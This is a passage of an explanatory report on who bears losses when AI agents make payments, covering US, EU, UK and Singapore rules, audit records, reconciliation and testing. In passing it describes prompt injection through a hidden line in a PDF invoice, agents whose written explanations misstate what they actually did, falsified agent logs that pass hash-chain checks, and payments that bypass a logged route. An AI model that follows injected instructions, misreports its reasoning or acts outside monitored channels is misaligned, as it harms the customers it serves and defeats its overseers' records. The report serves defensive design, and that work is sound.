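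A law firm's alert on Mondaq, a legal news site, applies the same reading to AI. Under that reading, if the household gave its agent the bank login and the agent sent $9,200 to the wrong account, the bank would owe the household nothing.

The wording is open to dispute. It refers to a "person" who received the means of access, and software isn't a person, although a court could treat the company behind the agent as one. A token that works at one shop for up to $500 gives an agent much less access than a password does. If a flaw let the agent spend $9,200 with that token, the consumer could argue that she never gave it access to make that payment.

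Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. A payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that somebody is acting for her, even if she privately set narrower limits. According to an alert on Mondaq, this standard is arguably broad enough to cover an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions.

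But a credit card holder can also dispute goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If the agent pays a fake shop $9,200 for a pump that never arrives, she should get her money back, and the loss passes to the merchant's side. If a real shop delivers exactly the pump the agent ordered and she dislikes the choice, her claim is weak. The alert warns merchants that some customers who regret a purchase like this will claim that delivery failed. Debit cards come under Regulation E and don't carry the same right. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute.

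Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs business transfers. A company and its bank can agree on a security procedure, such as a signed message from the company's system. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the company, even if nobody at the company authorised it. The company can avoid liability by proving that the order didn't come from anyone it had trusted with payments or anyone who gained access through its systems. A company that connected an agent to its bank will rarely be able to prove this.

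Under Article 4A, a bank can hold a company to an unauthorised order only if the bank also followed the company's written instructions about which orders to accept. Suppose an American firm gives its bank a written limit of $50,000 a day, and the bank agrees to it. If the bank then lets an unauthorised $60,000 order through, the firm has a good claim to the money. The firm has no such claim if the limit was written only into the platform's software.

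### The same payment in the EU and the UK

The EU's second Payment Services Directive gives customers stronger default protection. A payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It also has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that the correct password was entered isn't necessarily enough. A business can agree to give up some of these protections, including the rule on proof, so the French firm should read its bank contract before it connects an agent.

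| How the €9,200 went astray | Did the firm authorise it? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief stole the platform's credentials and sent the order himself | No | The bank refunds the firm, unless the firm was grossly negligent, and may claim from the platform |
| A hidden line in a PDF led the agent to pay a thief's account | Unsettled | The firm, if the order counts as its own; otherwise the bank, which may claim from the platform |
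| The agent confused two genuine suppliers | Probably | The firm, which can ask the wrong supplier to return the money |

The hidden line is the difficult case. The bank will say the firm agreed to treat every correctly signed order from the platform as its own. The firm will reply that it consented only to payments to approved suppliers, and that the thief chose this account.

The agreed text of the EU's new payment regulation, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation on payment services in the internal market* (2026), may help the firm because it adds that a payment is not authorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the customer's consent. A thief who changes the account number through a PDF has arguably modified the payment, but he altered an invoice before any payment order existed. That resembles ordinary invoice fraud, where the law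 generally treats a deceived clerk's payment as authorised.

British law keeps the directive's main rules and adds a refund for people tricked into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities up to £85,000 for most such domestic transfers, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The scheme covers transfers in which a fraudster deceived the customer. If the fraudster deceived only her software, she would have to persuade the bank, or later the ombudsman, that this counts as deceiving her.

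The new EU regulation provides a narrower refund, which covers only consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank or payment provider. The refund does not cover a household that pays a fake plumber's invoice, or the French firm.

### The customer against the platform

Even if the firm can't recover the €9,200 from its bank, it may have a claim against the platform whose agent made the payment. Lawyers disagree about how much of this law is unsettled. The alert on Mondaq describes disputes between American customers and their banks as largely settled, and disputes between customers and agent providers as the real risk. For Europe and Britain, the law firm Ashurst says more generally that it is unclear who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate or misreads its instructions. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* finds no specific British guidance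 on this question.

Without a statute, American courts would apply the general law of agency case by case. The result would depend on what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive. In the alert's example, an agent books a flight that matches every stated preference but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The customer could argue that the instructions implied a usable ticket. Similarly, for an invoice, the firm could argue that "pay this supplier" always meant paying the supplier's real account.

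The contract may matter more than these arguments. Suppose the platform's terms limit its liability to one year's fees, and the French firm pays €3,000 a year. Even if the firm wins, it recovers less than a third of its loss. A large customer might negotiate a higher limit, but a household has to accept the terms or go without the agent.

Card networks fill part of the gap with their own contracts. According to the alert, Visa requires agent providers to register, authenticate the customer's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep transaction records. A provider that complies will probably avoid network fines, but the customer can still sue it for exceeding her instructions.

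All of this favours a precise mandate and a retrievable record of it. The alert says the record should show what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, so a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough. The signed mandate and the token for one exact payment would supply most of that evidence. They can also be evidence against the platform, because they make it easy to prove that its agent paid someone the customer never approved.

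### Strong customer authentication

In the EU and the UK, banks generally have to apply strong customer authentication to electronic payments. The customer proves her identity with at least two of three independent elements: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, she must also see the amount and the payee, and the resulting code works only for that amount and payee. An authorisation token that covers one exact proposal applies the same idea.

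Ashurst says that the requirement applies when an agent initiates a payment for somebody. An agent has no fingerprint, so a person has to authenticate at some point. Solicitors Journal describes three possible routes:

- The customer authenticates once, and the agent uses a token derived from that for later payments.
- She authenticates when she sets up the agent and authorises it to act from then on.
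- She tells her bank that certain payees are trusted, so that payments to them need no further authentication.

In each case the agent later decides what to buy and when to pay, so the customer may never see the amount, even though the rules require that she does. Solicitors Journal leaves open whether regulators would accept this arrangement, since it has to meet the requirement in substance as well as form.

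The trusted-payee route is the closest to the French firm's list of approved suppliers. It stops the agent from paying anyone who isn't on the list without the director's phone, but it has the same gaps as any payee list.

Under the EU's technical standards, a bank may skip strong authentication for business payments that go through a dedicated corporate process, if the national regulator is satisfied that the process is equally secure. Many companies already pay suppliers this way. The exemption makes it practical for an agent to pay hundreds of invoices without someone authenticating each payment, but security then depends on the corporate system. If the agent can sign orders in that system, a payment triggered by prompt injection faces no human check or authentication request from the bank.

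Pinsent Masons' *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* argues that the authentication rules suit payments initiated by people but work poorly for agents that make many payments. For now, banks have a financial reason to be strict, because a consumer normally bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment if the bank fails to apply strong authentication where the law requires it.

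### The EU's new payment regulation

The EU is replacing the directive with a third directive on licensing and a Payment Services Regulation that will apply directly in every member state. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position in late October 2026 and that the Parliament's economic committee then approved the regulation by 45 votes to two. The Parliament provisionally scheduled its final vote for 14 December.

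Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. If the EU publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, most of its rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. The payee name check will extend to all credit transfers six months after that. Until the main rules apply, the current directive determines who bears the €9,200.

The regulation doesn't create a category for AI agents, but several of its rules bear directly on their design.

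**Spending limits at the bank.** Customers will have the right to cap each payment or their total spending over a period, and the bank will have to refuse any order that exceeds the cap. Banks already have to offer such limits for instant euro transfers. The French firm could set its €10,000 and €50,000 limits at the bank, where neither the agent nor the platform can change them.

If somebody raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours. The customer may shorten this delay or opt out of it, but that change also takes effect only after the existing delay. A thief who gets into the director's account therefore can't remove the delay and immediately empty the account. The bank must also notify her at once of any request for an increase.

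**Withdrawing consent.** A customer may withdraw consent to a series of payments, and every later payment in the series is then unauthorised. Banks must provide a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw the permissions they have given to other payment companies, and must pass changes on to those companies without undue delay. This gives the platform a legal reason to make its emergency stop fast. If a €9,200 payment goes out on an old token three minutes after the director withdrew consent to the series, the provider could bear the loss.

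**Payment initiation.** A payment initiation provider may act only with the customer's consent, and may not hold her money or change the amount or payee. If she denies having authorised a payment, the provider has to prove, for its own part of the process, that she did. An executor that refuses any order whose fingerprint differs from the approved proposal would help the provider avoid changing the amount or payee and prove that the customer authorised the payment.

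The regulation also forbids the bank to verify the consent the customer gave to such a company. This rule protects competition, because banks could otherwise obstruct their rivals by questioning every permission. For agents, this means the French firm's bank may enforce the firm's own spending limits but may not insist on checking the mandate behind each of the platform's orders.

William Fry's *PSR PSD3 EU payment services legislation is agreed* says that a bank must refuse a payment if the name and account don't match. The April text instead extends the existing name check, which only warns the payer, to other transfers. If the bank doesn't do the check properly and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, the bank must refund it.

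A platform that supplies only technical services and never holds the money doesn't need a licence, but payment initiation doesn't count as a technical service. Taylor Wessing's *Agentic AI in payments* (2026) concludes that a company can hardly offer a complete payment agent in the EU without a licence or a licensed partner. In France, the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution supervises payment institutions, according to Mondaq's *The New EU Payments Rulebook (PSD3/PSR)*.

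### What supervisors expect of financial firms

Loss rules take effect after a payment has gone wrong, but supervisors also tell banks and payment firms how to manage their systems beforehand. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) identifies two concerns shared by regulators in different parts of the world. Firms must remain accountable for the agents they deploy, and they need a way to tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

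| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding law since January 2025 | Banks, payment institutions and most other financial firms |
| UK operational resilience rules | Binding, in full effect since March 2025 | Banks, payment firms and others |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with the main duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 | Providers and users of AI systems |
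| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Guidance, phased in from October 2027 to October 2028 | All financial institutions in Singapore |
| Singapore's Know Your Agent protocol | Proposal | Banks and customers' agents |
| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | Draft for consultation; the final version will not be binding | Financial institutions worldwide |
| US guidance on model risk, April 2026 | Guidance that excludes agentic AI | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |

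In finance, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not paying invoices. An agent that pays bills and also decides which customers get credit would come under the high-risk rules for the credit decisions.

**Accountability and inventories.** The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they apply to every kind of AI. A firm's board and senior managers should set the level of risk they accept and make clear who is responsible. The Business Times reports that they don't need to create a separate AI committee. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* adds that firms should keep an inventory of their AI and assess the risk of each use.

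For payment agents, the inventory should match the register that the authorisation service consults. If the service refuses every agent that isn't in the register, nobody can start using a new one without registering it. Each entry can name the responsible person, the model version and the largest amount the agent may move. A list that staff update by hand once a year would satisfy an auditor for a while but wouldn't stop an unregistered agent from making payments.

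**Testing and change control.** The guidelines call for testing, human oversight, cybersecurity, monitoring and change control in proportion to the risk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and those on controls over the AI life cycle start a year later. The life-cycle controls include much of what would protect a payment, so a bank that launches an agent in 2027 shouldn't wait for the later date to adopt them.

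A bank should also treat a new model, a longer supplier list and a higher limit as changes that need testing. The authority and the industry have published a toolkit with a practical handbook, and it covers agentic AI, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*.

**Suppliers.** A Singapore bank remains accountable for AI that another company built or runs. If it can't get enough assurance from the supplier, it should add its own controls, and if the risk is still too high, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. A bank can seldom inspect a large model developer's training data or predict the effect of the developer's next update. Limits outside the model are a good compensating control, because the bank can test them without the developer's help. Replacing the model is also easier if the mandate and the payment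 rules aren't written into its instructions.

DORA turns similar expectations into binding duties in the EU. Financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers. For important functions, they must also have audit rights in their contracts and a plan for leaving the supplier. If the invoice platform becomes a licensed payment institution, it has these duties itself. If it only sells software to a bank, the bank will pass many of them on through its contract. A manufacturer that uses the software to pay its bills isn't a financial firm, so DORA doesn't apply to it.

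British resilience rules require a firm to identify its important services, decide how much disruption to each would cause intolerable harm, and stay below that level even in a severe but plausible failure. A bank therefore can't rely only on holding every payment until the model comes back. It needs a tested process that works without the agent, such as a planned fallback with limited service or staff who can pay urgent bills by hand. The rules don't require the bank to let a payment through when a check is missing.

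DORA also requires firms to report major technology incidents, with a first notice no later than 24 hours after they become aware of one. If an update made an agent send 3,000 wrong payments overnight, the platform would need to know by morning how many had settled, how many still had an unknown outcome and whose money was involved. A platform that records separate payment states and an identifier for each tenant can get these facts from its records without searching the agent's conversations.

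British regulators will probably want evidence of how an agent decided on an action, according to Solicitors Journal. The journal suggests logging the agent's inputs and outputs, the payment instruction and the time of each step, and having the technical and contractual means to suspend the agent at once. Sasha Mills of the Bank of England has described similar guardrails, including narrow permissions that the customer can revoke, human approval of key decisions, logs that an auditor can check, and an instant pause. Her remarks are an official's view rather than a rule, and they come from a brief summary in HeadTopics' *MAS Launches AI Missions to Close Regulatory Gap in Financial Tech*.

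### What the Financial Stability Board's draft leaves to firms

The Financial Stability Board brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from large economies. Its 2026 consultation proposes twelve sound practices for AI in finance. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* summarises parts of the draft and criticises others. GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, has a commercial interest and a patent application covering a design that keeps authority outside the model.

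According to the response, the draft acknowledges that a firm may be unable to undo an agent's mistake and that people can't monitor large numbers of agent decisions in real time, and suggests that a second AI may have to help monitor them. Sprung objects that the firm would still be governing the agent's behaviour, when it should first decide what authorises an action. She wants the final version to require an explicit decision, recorded outside the model, before any consequential step.

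Her commercial interest is a reason to check her argument, but the argument holds up because monitoring can't reverse an instant transfer. Her proposal closely resembles the separation that Gong and colleagues and Singapore's SAFR paper had already described. She reports that her prototype meets its own specification but doesn't compare it with other designs.

One of the draft's case studies shows the separation in practice. A bank's agent proposes new fraud-detection rules, and the bank's fraud team approves each rule before it takes effect. This works because new rules are rare compared with payments. For payments, people can be more effective by setting the rules and deciding the exceptions than by approving each one.

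### The gap in American guidance

The American banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026, replacing a framework that banks had used since 2011. According to Sprung's paper, which accompanies GOLDAi's response, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software from its definition of a model.

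On the invoice platform, the guidance excludes the language model that reads the invoice, because it is generative, and the authorisation service, because it applies fixed rules. It probably covers a statistical fraud score that can hold the payment. A bank that relied only on its model-risk team could therefore review the fraud score carefully but never examine the model that proposes the payment or the service that permits it.

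Those components remain subject to supervision. The footnote says that a bank's wider risk management should determine the controls for them, and supervisors can act on unsafe practices. The agencies also planned to ask the industry for information about AI, including agents. In February, the US Treasury released an industry-led framework with 230 control objectives, which is not binding.

The market access rule requires securities brokers to put limits on orders, whether or not an AI placed them. No American rule requires banks to put equivalent limits on a company's outgoing invoice payments.

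### Know Your Agent

Know-your-customer rules have long required banks to check a customer's identity before opening an account. On 19 November 2026, Chia Der Jiun of the Monetary Authority of Singapore announced plans for a Know Your Agent protocol that would give banks similar information about the software acting for a customer. The Straits Times reports that the protocol would also let a bank set up a dedicated secure channel for agents.

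If the agent used a separate channel instead of sharing the director's password, the bank could let the director pay anyone but limit her agent to existing suppliers. She could also stop the agent without locking herself out. This requires separate credentials for the agent, each tied to a mandate that the bank can read.

The protocol's description of an agent's reliability will be harder to get right. An agent that made 10,000 good payments last year may run on a different model today. If the agent's own developer supplies the rating, the bank learns little from it. An independent test would be better, but somebody would have to pay for it and repeat it after each update. Even an accurate rating covers only payments in general, so the bank can't use it to check whether a supplier really changed its account this morning.

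The authority hasn't published a specification. The Business Times describes its role as facilitating the protocol, so industry groups may do much of the writing. Chia also asked who is responsible when an agent acts incorrectly or exceeds its instructions, but he didn't answer. HeadTopics reports a government position that institutions and enterprises will remain legally accountable for what such systems do on their behalf. That position weakens the excuse that the AI was to blame, but it doesn't settle how a bank and an enterprise that each ran an agent would split a €9,200 loss.

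The EU couldn't adopt the protocol unchanged. If an agent works through a licensed payment initiation company, a bank that demanded to inspect the agent's mandate might break the new regulation's ban on verifying consent. The EU would have to make an exception, or let the initiation company check the mandate and bear the loss if it failed to check properly.

### Do agents need their own rules?

Pinsent Masons expects new rules that cover consent and make clear who is liable for agents' errors. The best argument for them is that a company that could prevent a loss may not have to pay for it. Suppose an extra payee check costs a platform €0.02 a payment and prevents one €9,200 loss in every 100,000 payments, which saves about €0.09 a payment. The platform may still omit the check if customers bear those losses and can't easily compare platforms' safety.

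The new EU regulation only partly corrects this. A licensed payment initiation company must prove authorisation and compensate the bank for unauthorised payments it is responsible for. But the agent's developer may be only a technical supplier. The regulation makes technical suppliers liable, up to the amount of the payment, for failing to support strong authentication, but not for choosing the wrong payee. At the November panel PYMNTS reported on, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

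There are also reasonable arguments for leaving the law alone. According to the alert on Mondaq, the division of risk between customers and banks is already clear enough, and courts have long dealt with employees and relatives who exceed their authority. Rules about a particular technology also become outdated. The European Commission proposed the new payment regulation in June 2023, and most of it won't apply before November 2028. Detailed rules written for the AI of 2023 would be more than five years old when they took effect. Sprung likewise wants regulators to specify outcomes and leave the choice of technology open.

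If providers had to pay for every disappointing purchase, a customer who told her agent to buy "something suitable" could claim a refund whenever she changed her mind. Providers would respond by asking her to confirm everything, which would remove most of the benefit of using an agent, or by raising prices for customers who give careful instructions.

Existing duties already justify most of the guardrail design. Even without a law specific to agents, a supervisor can criticise a bank for failing to enforce limits, keep records or control its suppliers. New rules would add the most where those duties don't apply, in the relationship between consumers and agent providers and in the treatment of delegated authentication.

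Lawmakers could extend the EU's rule on proof to agent providers, who would have to refund a disputed payment unless they could show that it fell within the mandate the customer signed. If a hidden line of text made the agent send €9,200 to an account the mandate didn't allow, the provider would bear the loss. If the agent bought a more expensive pump than necessary but stayed within the signed €10,000 limit, the customer would bear the extra cost. This would give providers a reason to enforce mandates and customers a reason to write them carefully. Courts would still have to settle disputes such as the one over the flight with a one-hour connection.

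## Records, reconciliation and testing

If the French firm disputes the €9,200 payment a year later, the platform has to prove why its authorisation service allowed the payment and what happened to the money. By then the supplier may have a new bank account, the firm may have replaced its payment rules and the model may no longer be available. The record therefore needs copies of the facts as they stood when the payment was made, because a link to the current supplier register could lead to the wrong account number.

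### The record of one payment

This is the record for the invoice for 40 filters. The bank's first reply was lost, so the outcome was unknown for almost 90 seconds.

| What to record | For this invoice |
|---|---|
| Customer, agent and responsible person | Tenant FR-031; the invoice agent and its model version; the finance director |
| Mandate | Approved suppliers, €10,000 a payment, €50,000 a day, until 31 December |
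| Proposal | €9,200 to supplier S-114's registered account by ordinary euro transfer, with the proposal's fingerprint |
| Information used, with its origin | The PDF (untrusted); an order for 40 filters at €230; a warehouse entry for 40 filters |
| Results of checks, with times | Account name matches; no sanctions match; €18,000 already paid today |
| Rules and approvals | Version 14, which required no human approval |
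| Decision | Granted at 10:00:00, reason code `ALL_RULES_PASSED`, token valid until 10:01:00 |
| Execution | Sent at 10:00:04; no reply by 10:00:34; repeated at 10:02:00 with the same idempotency key and fresh permission |
| Outcome | At 10:02:01 the bank confirmed that the payment became final at 10:00:09 |
| Reconciliation | Matched with the bank statement, the order and the accounts the next morning |

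Gong and colleagues point out that a firm needs evidence from before a payment, such as an approval, to show that someone had authority to pay, and evidence from after it, such as a bank receipt, to show that the money moved. Their test defined 13 fields for each record. The separated design filled in all 13, the prompt policy seven and the agent with direct access five. These counts don't measure whether the content was true.

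The service also needs to record the payments it refuses. Tallam wants auditors to be able to tell a missing record from an action that never happened. If the service writes nothing when it refuses a €12,000 bill, an auditor can't tell whether it refused the bill, never received it or lost the record.

Opinions differ on how much of the agent's own text to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging inputs, tool calls, results and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a complete transcript is unnecessary and sometimes unsafe, and its design records categories, reason codes and fingerprints instead. On the invoice platform, a transcript would include every PDF the agent read, with any names and signatures in it. A sensible compromise is to keep the fields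 in the table for as long as the law requires and store transcripts separately, for a shorter time and with fewer people allowed to read them.

### The reason code and the model's explanation

Anyone with the stored inputs and version 14 of the rules can rerun the decision on the €9,200 invoice and get `ALL_RULES_PASSED` again. This result fully explains why the service allowed the payment, but not why the agent proposed it.

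An agent may write, "I compared the invoice with the purchase order and the quantities matched," when the log of its tool calls shows that it never opened the purchase order. Even if it did open the order, the comparison may not be why it proposed the payment, because it might have done so whatever the order contained.

An engineer can test this by changing the order from 40 filters to 30 and rerunning the agent several times. If it proposes €9,200 just as often, the matching quantities were not the reason. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses experiments like this to evaluate models' explanations. In one of its examples, the model's background knowledge overrode the user's explicit request, and nothing in the written reasoning showed this.

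Developers publish limited evidence on how often a model's written reasoning differs from its actual reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests for this, but their methods differ, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set. The record should therefore mark the agent's explanation as unverified.

### Tamper-evident logs

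A platform that keeps its own records could change them after a dispute begins. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Software calculates a fingerprint for each record from the record itself and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, record i)

If somebody changes €9,200 to €2,900 in record 500, the fingerprints of that record and every later record change. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate them all. To make such changes detectable, the platform can send its latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor, every hour. The fingerprints in a rewritten log won't match those the auditor already holds.

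The chain can't reveal a payment that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no analysis of such a log can make up for missing entries. Suppose the log contains three payments, each with a valid token. The agent may have made only those three, or it may have made a fourth through a browser still logged in to the bank, with no token and no log entry. The log is identical in both cases and every signature is valid, so someone who reads only the log can't confirm that every payment had a token.

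The software that runs an agent's tool calls normally also writes the agent's log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one such program falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the program's own hash-chain check.

Reading the records carefully didn't help much either. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, the model that best distinguished altered copies from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. People voting in groups of three flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers then compared logs mechanically with a second record kept outside the agent's software. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tests used programming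 tasks, but the method also applies to payments, where the bank already keeps a second record.

Records can also be lost by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested what happens when several programs write to an audit log at the same time. Two programs lost 9.66% of the records and eight lost 31.32%, without any error message. Numbering the records helps, because a jump from 502 to 504 shows that record 503 is missing. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes such numbering for each channel an agent can use, but it works only on channels that the recording software monitors. A payment made through an unmonitored browser would not get a number.

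### Reconciling payments with authorisations and deliveries

Reconciliation compares what the service authorised, what the bank paid and what the firm received. It has to run in both directions. Looking up each token in the bank statement finds authorised payments that were never made, and looking up each bank payment in the token log finds payments that nobody authorised.

| What the comparison finds | Possible cause | What to do |
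|---|---|---|
| A token but no bank payment | The order never left, or the bank rejected it | Get the bank's final answer before releasing the reserved amount |
| A bank payment but no token | Someone or something bypassed the executor | Block the route and investigate at once |
| A different amount or account | A bank charge, or a change after approval | Hold further payments to that supplier until someone explains it |
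| A payment but no delivery | A late supplier, or a fraud | Keep the case open and contact the supplier |

The platform has to match individual payments, not just compare totals. If one authorised payment of €9,200 failed and somebody made an unauthorised payment of the same amount on the same day, the totals would still agree.

The second row of the table is the most urgent, because the platform's €50,000 limit doesn't apply to payments that bypass its authorisation service. If the platform reconciles only once a day, such payments could continue unnoticed until the next morning. Bank alerts after each payment would shorten the delay. The agent also needs its own bank credentials, or the platform may be unable to tell whether an unexplained payment came from the agent or from an employee who paid an urgent bill by hand. Zhao describes a similar case, in which a mail server recorded four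 emails but the agent's signed log recorded only three. The auditor could not attribute the fourth email to the agent because a person might have used the same account.

To support the claim that every payment had a token, the platform needs a complete list of payments from every account the agent can reach, and a valid token for each one. The list must be complete because one unauthorised payment is enough to disprove the claim.

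When a firm pays after delivery, the purchase-order match already catches missing goods. Deposits and services bought in advance need a later check. Gong and colleagues included four cases, one in each of their financial areas, in which a payment was valid but the service never arrived. The prompt policy and the agent with direct access both marked all four complete, while the separated design kept them open. The result confirms that the separated design tracks delivery separately from payment, but with only four invented cases, it doesn't measure how well a company would detect missing services.

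An open case can still be forgotten, so in this design the record includes the case's age, the age at which it goes to someone more senior, whether the firm has set money aside for a possible loss, and who may write the loss off. If the French firm paid a €9,200 deposit for a machine that is now 30 days late, the record should name the manager who must decide whether to chase the supplier or accept the loss. The prototype stored these fields but was not used to test whether anyone would act on them.

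### What a public blockchain can prove

Anyone can inspect payments on a public blockchain, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on one company's database. To examine what this adds, Gong and colleagues collected 1,700 recent transactions linked to 18 addresses on Base, a public blockchain. The addresses belong to services that process payments under the x402 scheme. They counted 1,193 of the transactions as likely x402 payments because they were successful transfers of the dollar stablecoin USDC that used a signed authorisation.

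| Question | Can the blockchain answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the money move, and in what order? | Yes |
| Which addresses paid and received, and how much? | Yes |
| When was the signed authorisation valid, and was it single-use? | Yes |
| Did a person or firm give an agent a mandate for this payment? | No |
| Which rules did the payer's system apply? | No |
| Did the buyer receive the service? | No |
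| How should the payer enter it in its accounts? | No |

A firm could also publish a fingerprint of its mandate on the blockchain. That would help prove that nobody changed the mandate later, but not that the right person had approved it. Similarly, the French firm's bank statement proves that €9,200 reached an account, but the firm needs its own records to prove that the payment was within the mandate and that the filters arrived.

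The sample also shows why transaction counts are weak evidence that agents are trading with one another. The 1,193 payments came to about $471, half of them were for $0.10 or less, and one recipient received 61% of them. At the time, the x402 website reported 75 million transactions in 30 days. Neither source proves that an AI agent started any given payment. The sample was not random, so its figures don't describe x402 as a whole.

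### Testing the whole system

Checks that work separately can still fail together, so a platform should test the complete system with a test bank. It should use the bank's records rather than the agent's report to judge whether a test passes, because an agent may report a payment it didn't make or fail to report one it did.

| Test | How to run it | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Send invoices with hidden instructions, new account numbers and false claims | No money reaches an account outside the supplier register |
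| Outages | Switch off each check in turn, then drop or delay the bank's replies | The service holds payments with a missing check, and nobody gets paid twice |
| Simultaneous payments | Propose ten €9,200 payments at once when €38,000 is already spent | The day's total never exceeds €50,000 |
| Cross-tenant requests | Ask for French data as a Belgian customer, and give both firms an invoice numbered 1001 | No data or money crosses over, and each firm pays its own bill |
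| Replay | Run past decisions through the authorisation service again | Every decision and reason code is the same |

The platform should also test ordinary invoices, because otherwise a service that refuses everything would pass most of these tests. Combining tests finds further faults. For example, a fake invoice might be blocked when the payee check is working but get through during an outage.

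Simultaneous payments are hard to test because the fault may appear only if two processes read the daily total within a few milliseconds of each other, so a test can pass by luck. Engineers can make the fault easier to trigger by adding a pause between reading the total and reserving the money. For the cross-tenant test, they can put a unique phrase in the Belgian firm's documents and search for it in everything the French firm's agent receives. This detects a leak even if the agent never repeats the phrase.

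Replay can also test new rules before they take effect. The platform can run last month's 20,000 proposals under version 15 and compare the results with those from version 14. If version 15 blocks 300 payments that version 14 allowed, staff can examine them before the switch.

Replaying the agent is harder because its output varies. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes between rerunning an agent with saved tool responses and rerunning it with live data. With live data, the €9,200 order would now appear as paid, so a good agent would not propose the payment again, and we would learn nothing about a new model from the difference. With the saved responses, the old and new models face the same task.

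An agent can make the same decision in every run even when its process is faulty. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) found that financial agents sometimes repeated a decision after using different tools, and that a record with the same omission every time could still pass a test of whether runs agree. An agent that never checks for a deposit will propose the same overpayment in all ten runs. The test therefore has to compare the result with the correct answer as well as with earlier runs.

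### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose the platform processes n ordinary invoices in a test and makes no wrong payments. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Trials with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Wrong payments a month at that rate, with 20,000 invoices |
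|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 2 |

A demonstration with 100 perfect payments is therefore weak evidence. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the platform would then need about 47,000 trials with only that one failure to support a rate of 1 in 10,000.

The test invoices have to resemble future ones, and the count has to restart from zero with a new model, as with the audits that would justify skipping human reviews. The errors must also be independent, which is unlikely if all 30,000 invoices come from one supplier and have the same layout.

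Fixed attack cases don't meet these conditions. The separated design blocked all 36 attacks in the test by Gong and colleagues, which would put the failure rate at no more than about 8% (3/36) if the cases were a random sample of criminals' attacks. But the researchers chose the cases themselves. Running each case 1,000 times wouldn't help, because the same code gives the same result every time. For fixed rules, testing the boundaries is more useful, for example with payments of €10,000.00 and €10,000.01.

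The formula doesn't fit adaptive attackers either, who change their method after each refusal. It assumes a constant failure rate, but their success rate rises as they learn, as it did in *Climbing the Hill*. Even if 30,000 attempts all fail, the next attacker may have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Once attackers find an invoice that works, they can send it to every customer. A report on a test with adaptive attackers should therefore state what they knew, which tools they had, how many attempts they made and whether any money moved.

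### Reliability profiles

Test results apply to a particular agent doing a particular job, but a claim that an agent is "99.9% reliable" specifies neither. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, would require such a claim to specify four things. An institution could specify them for the invoice agent as follows:

| Part of the claim | For the invoice agent |
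|---|---|
| Autonomy, from T0 (no power to act) to T4 (acts without approval at the time) | T4 within its limits |
| Task and setting | Supplier invoices in euros for one French firm |
| Permitted and prohibited actions | May read documents and move funds; may not edit the supplier register or create other agents |
| Controls | Payment limits, approved payees, single-use tokens and the emergency stop |

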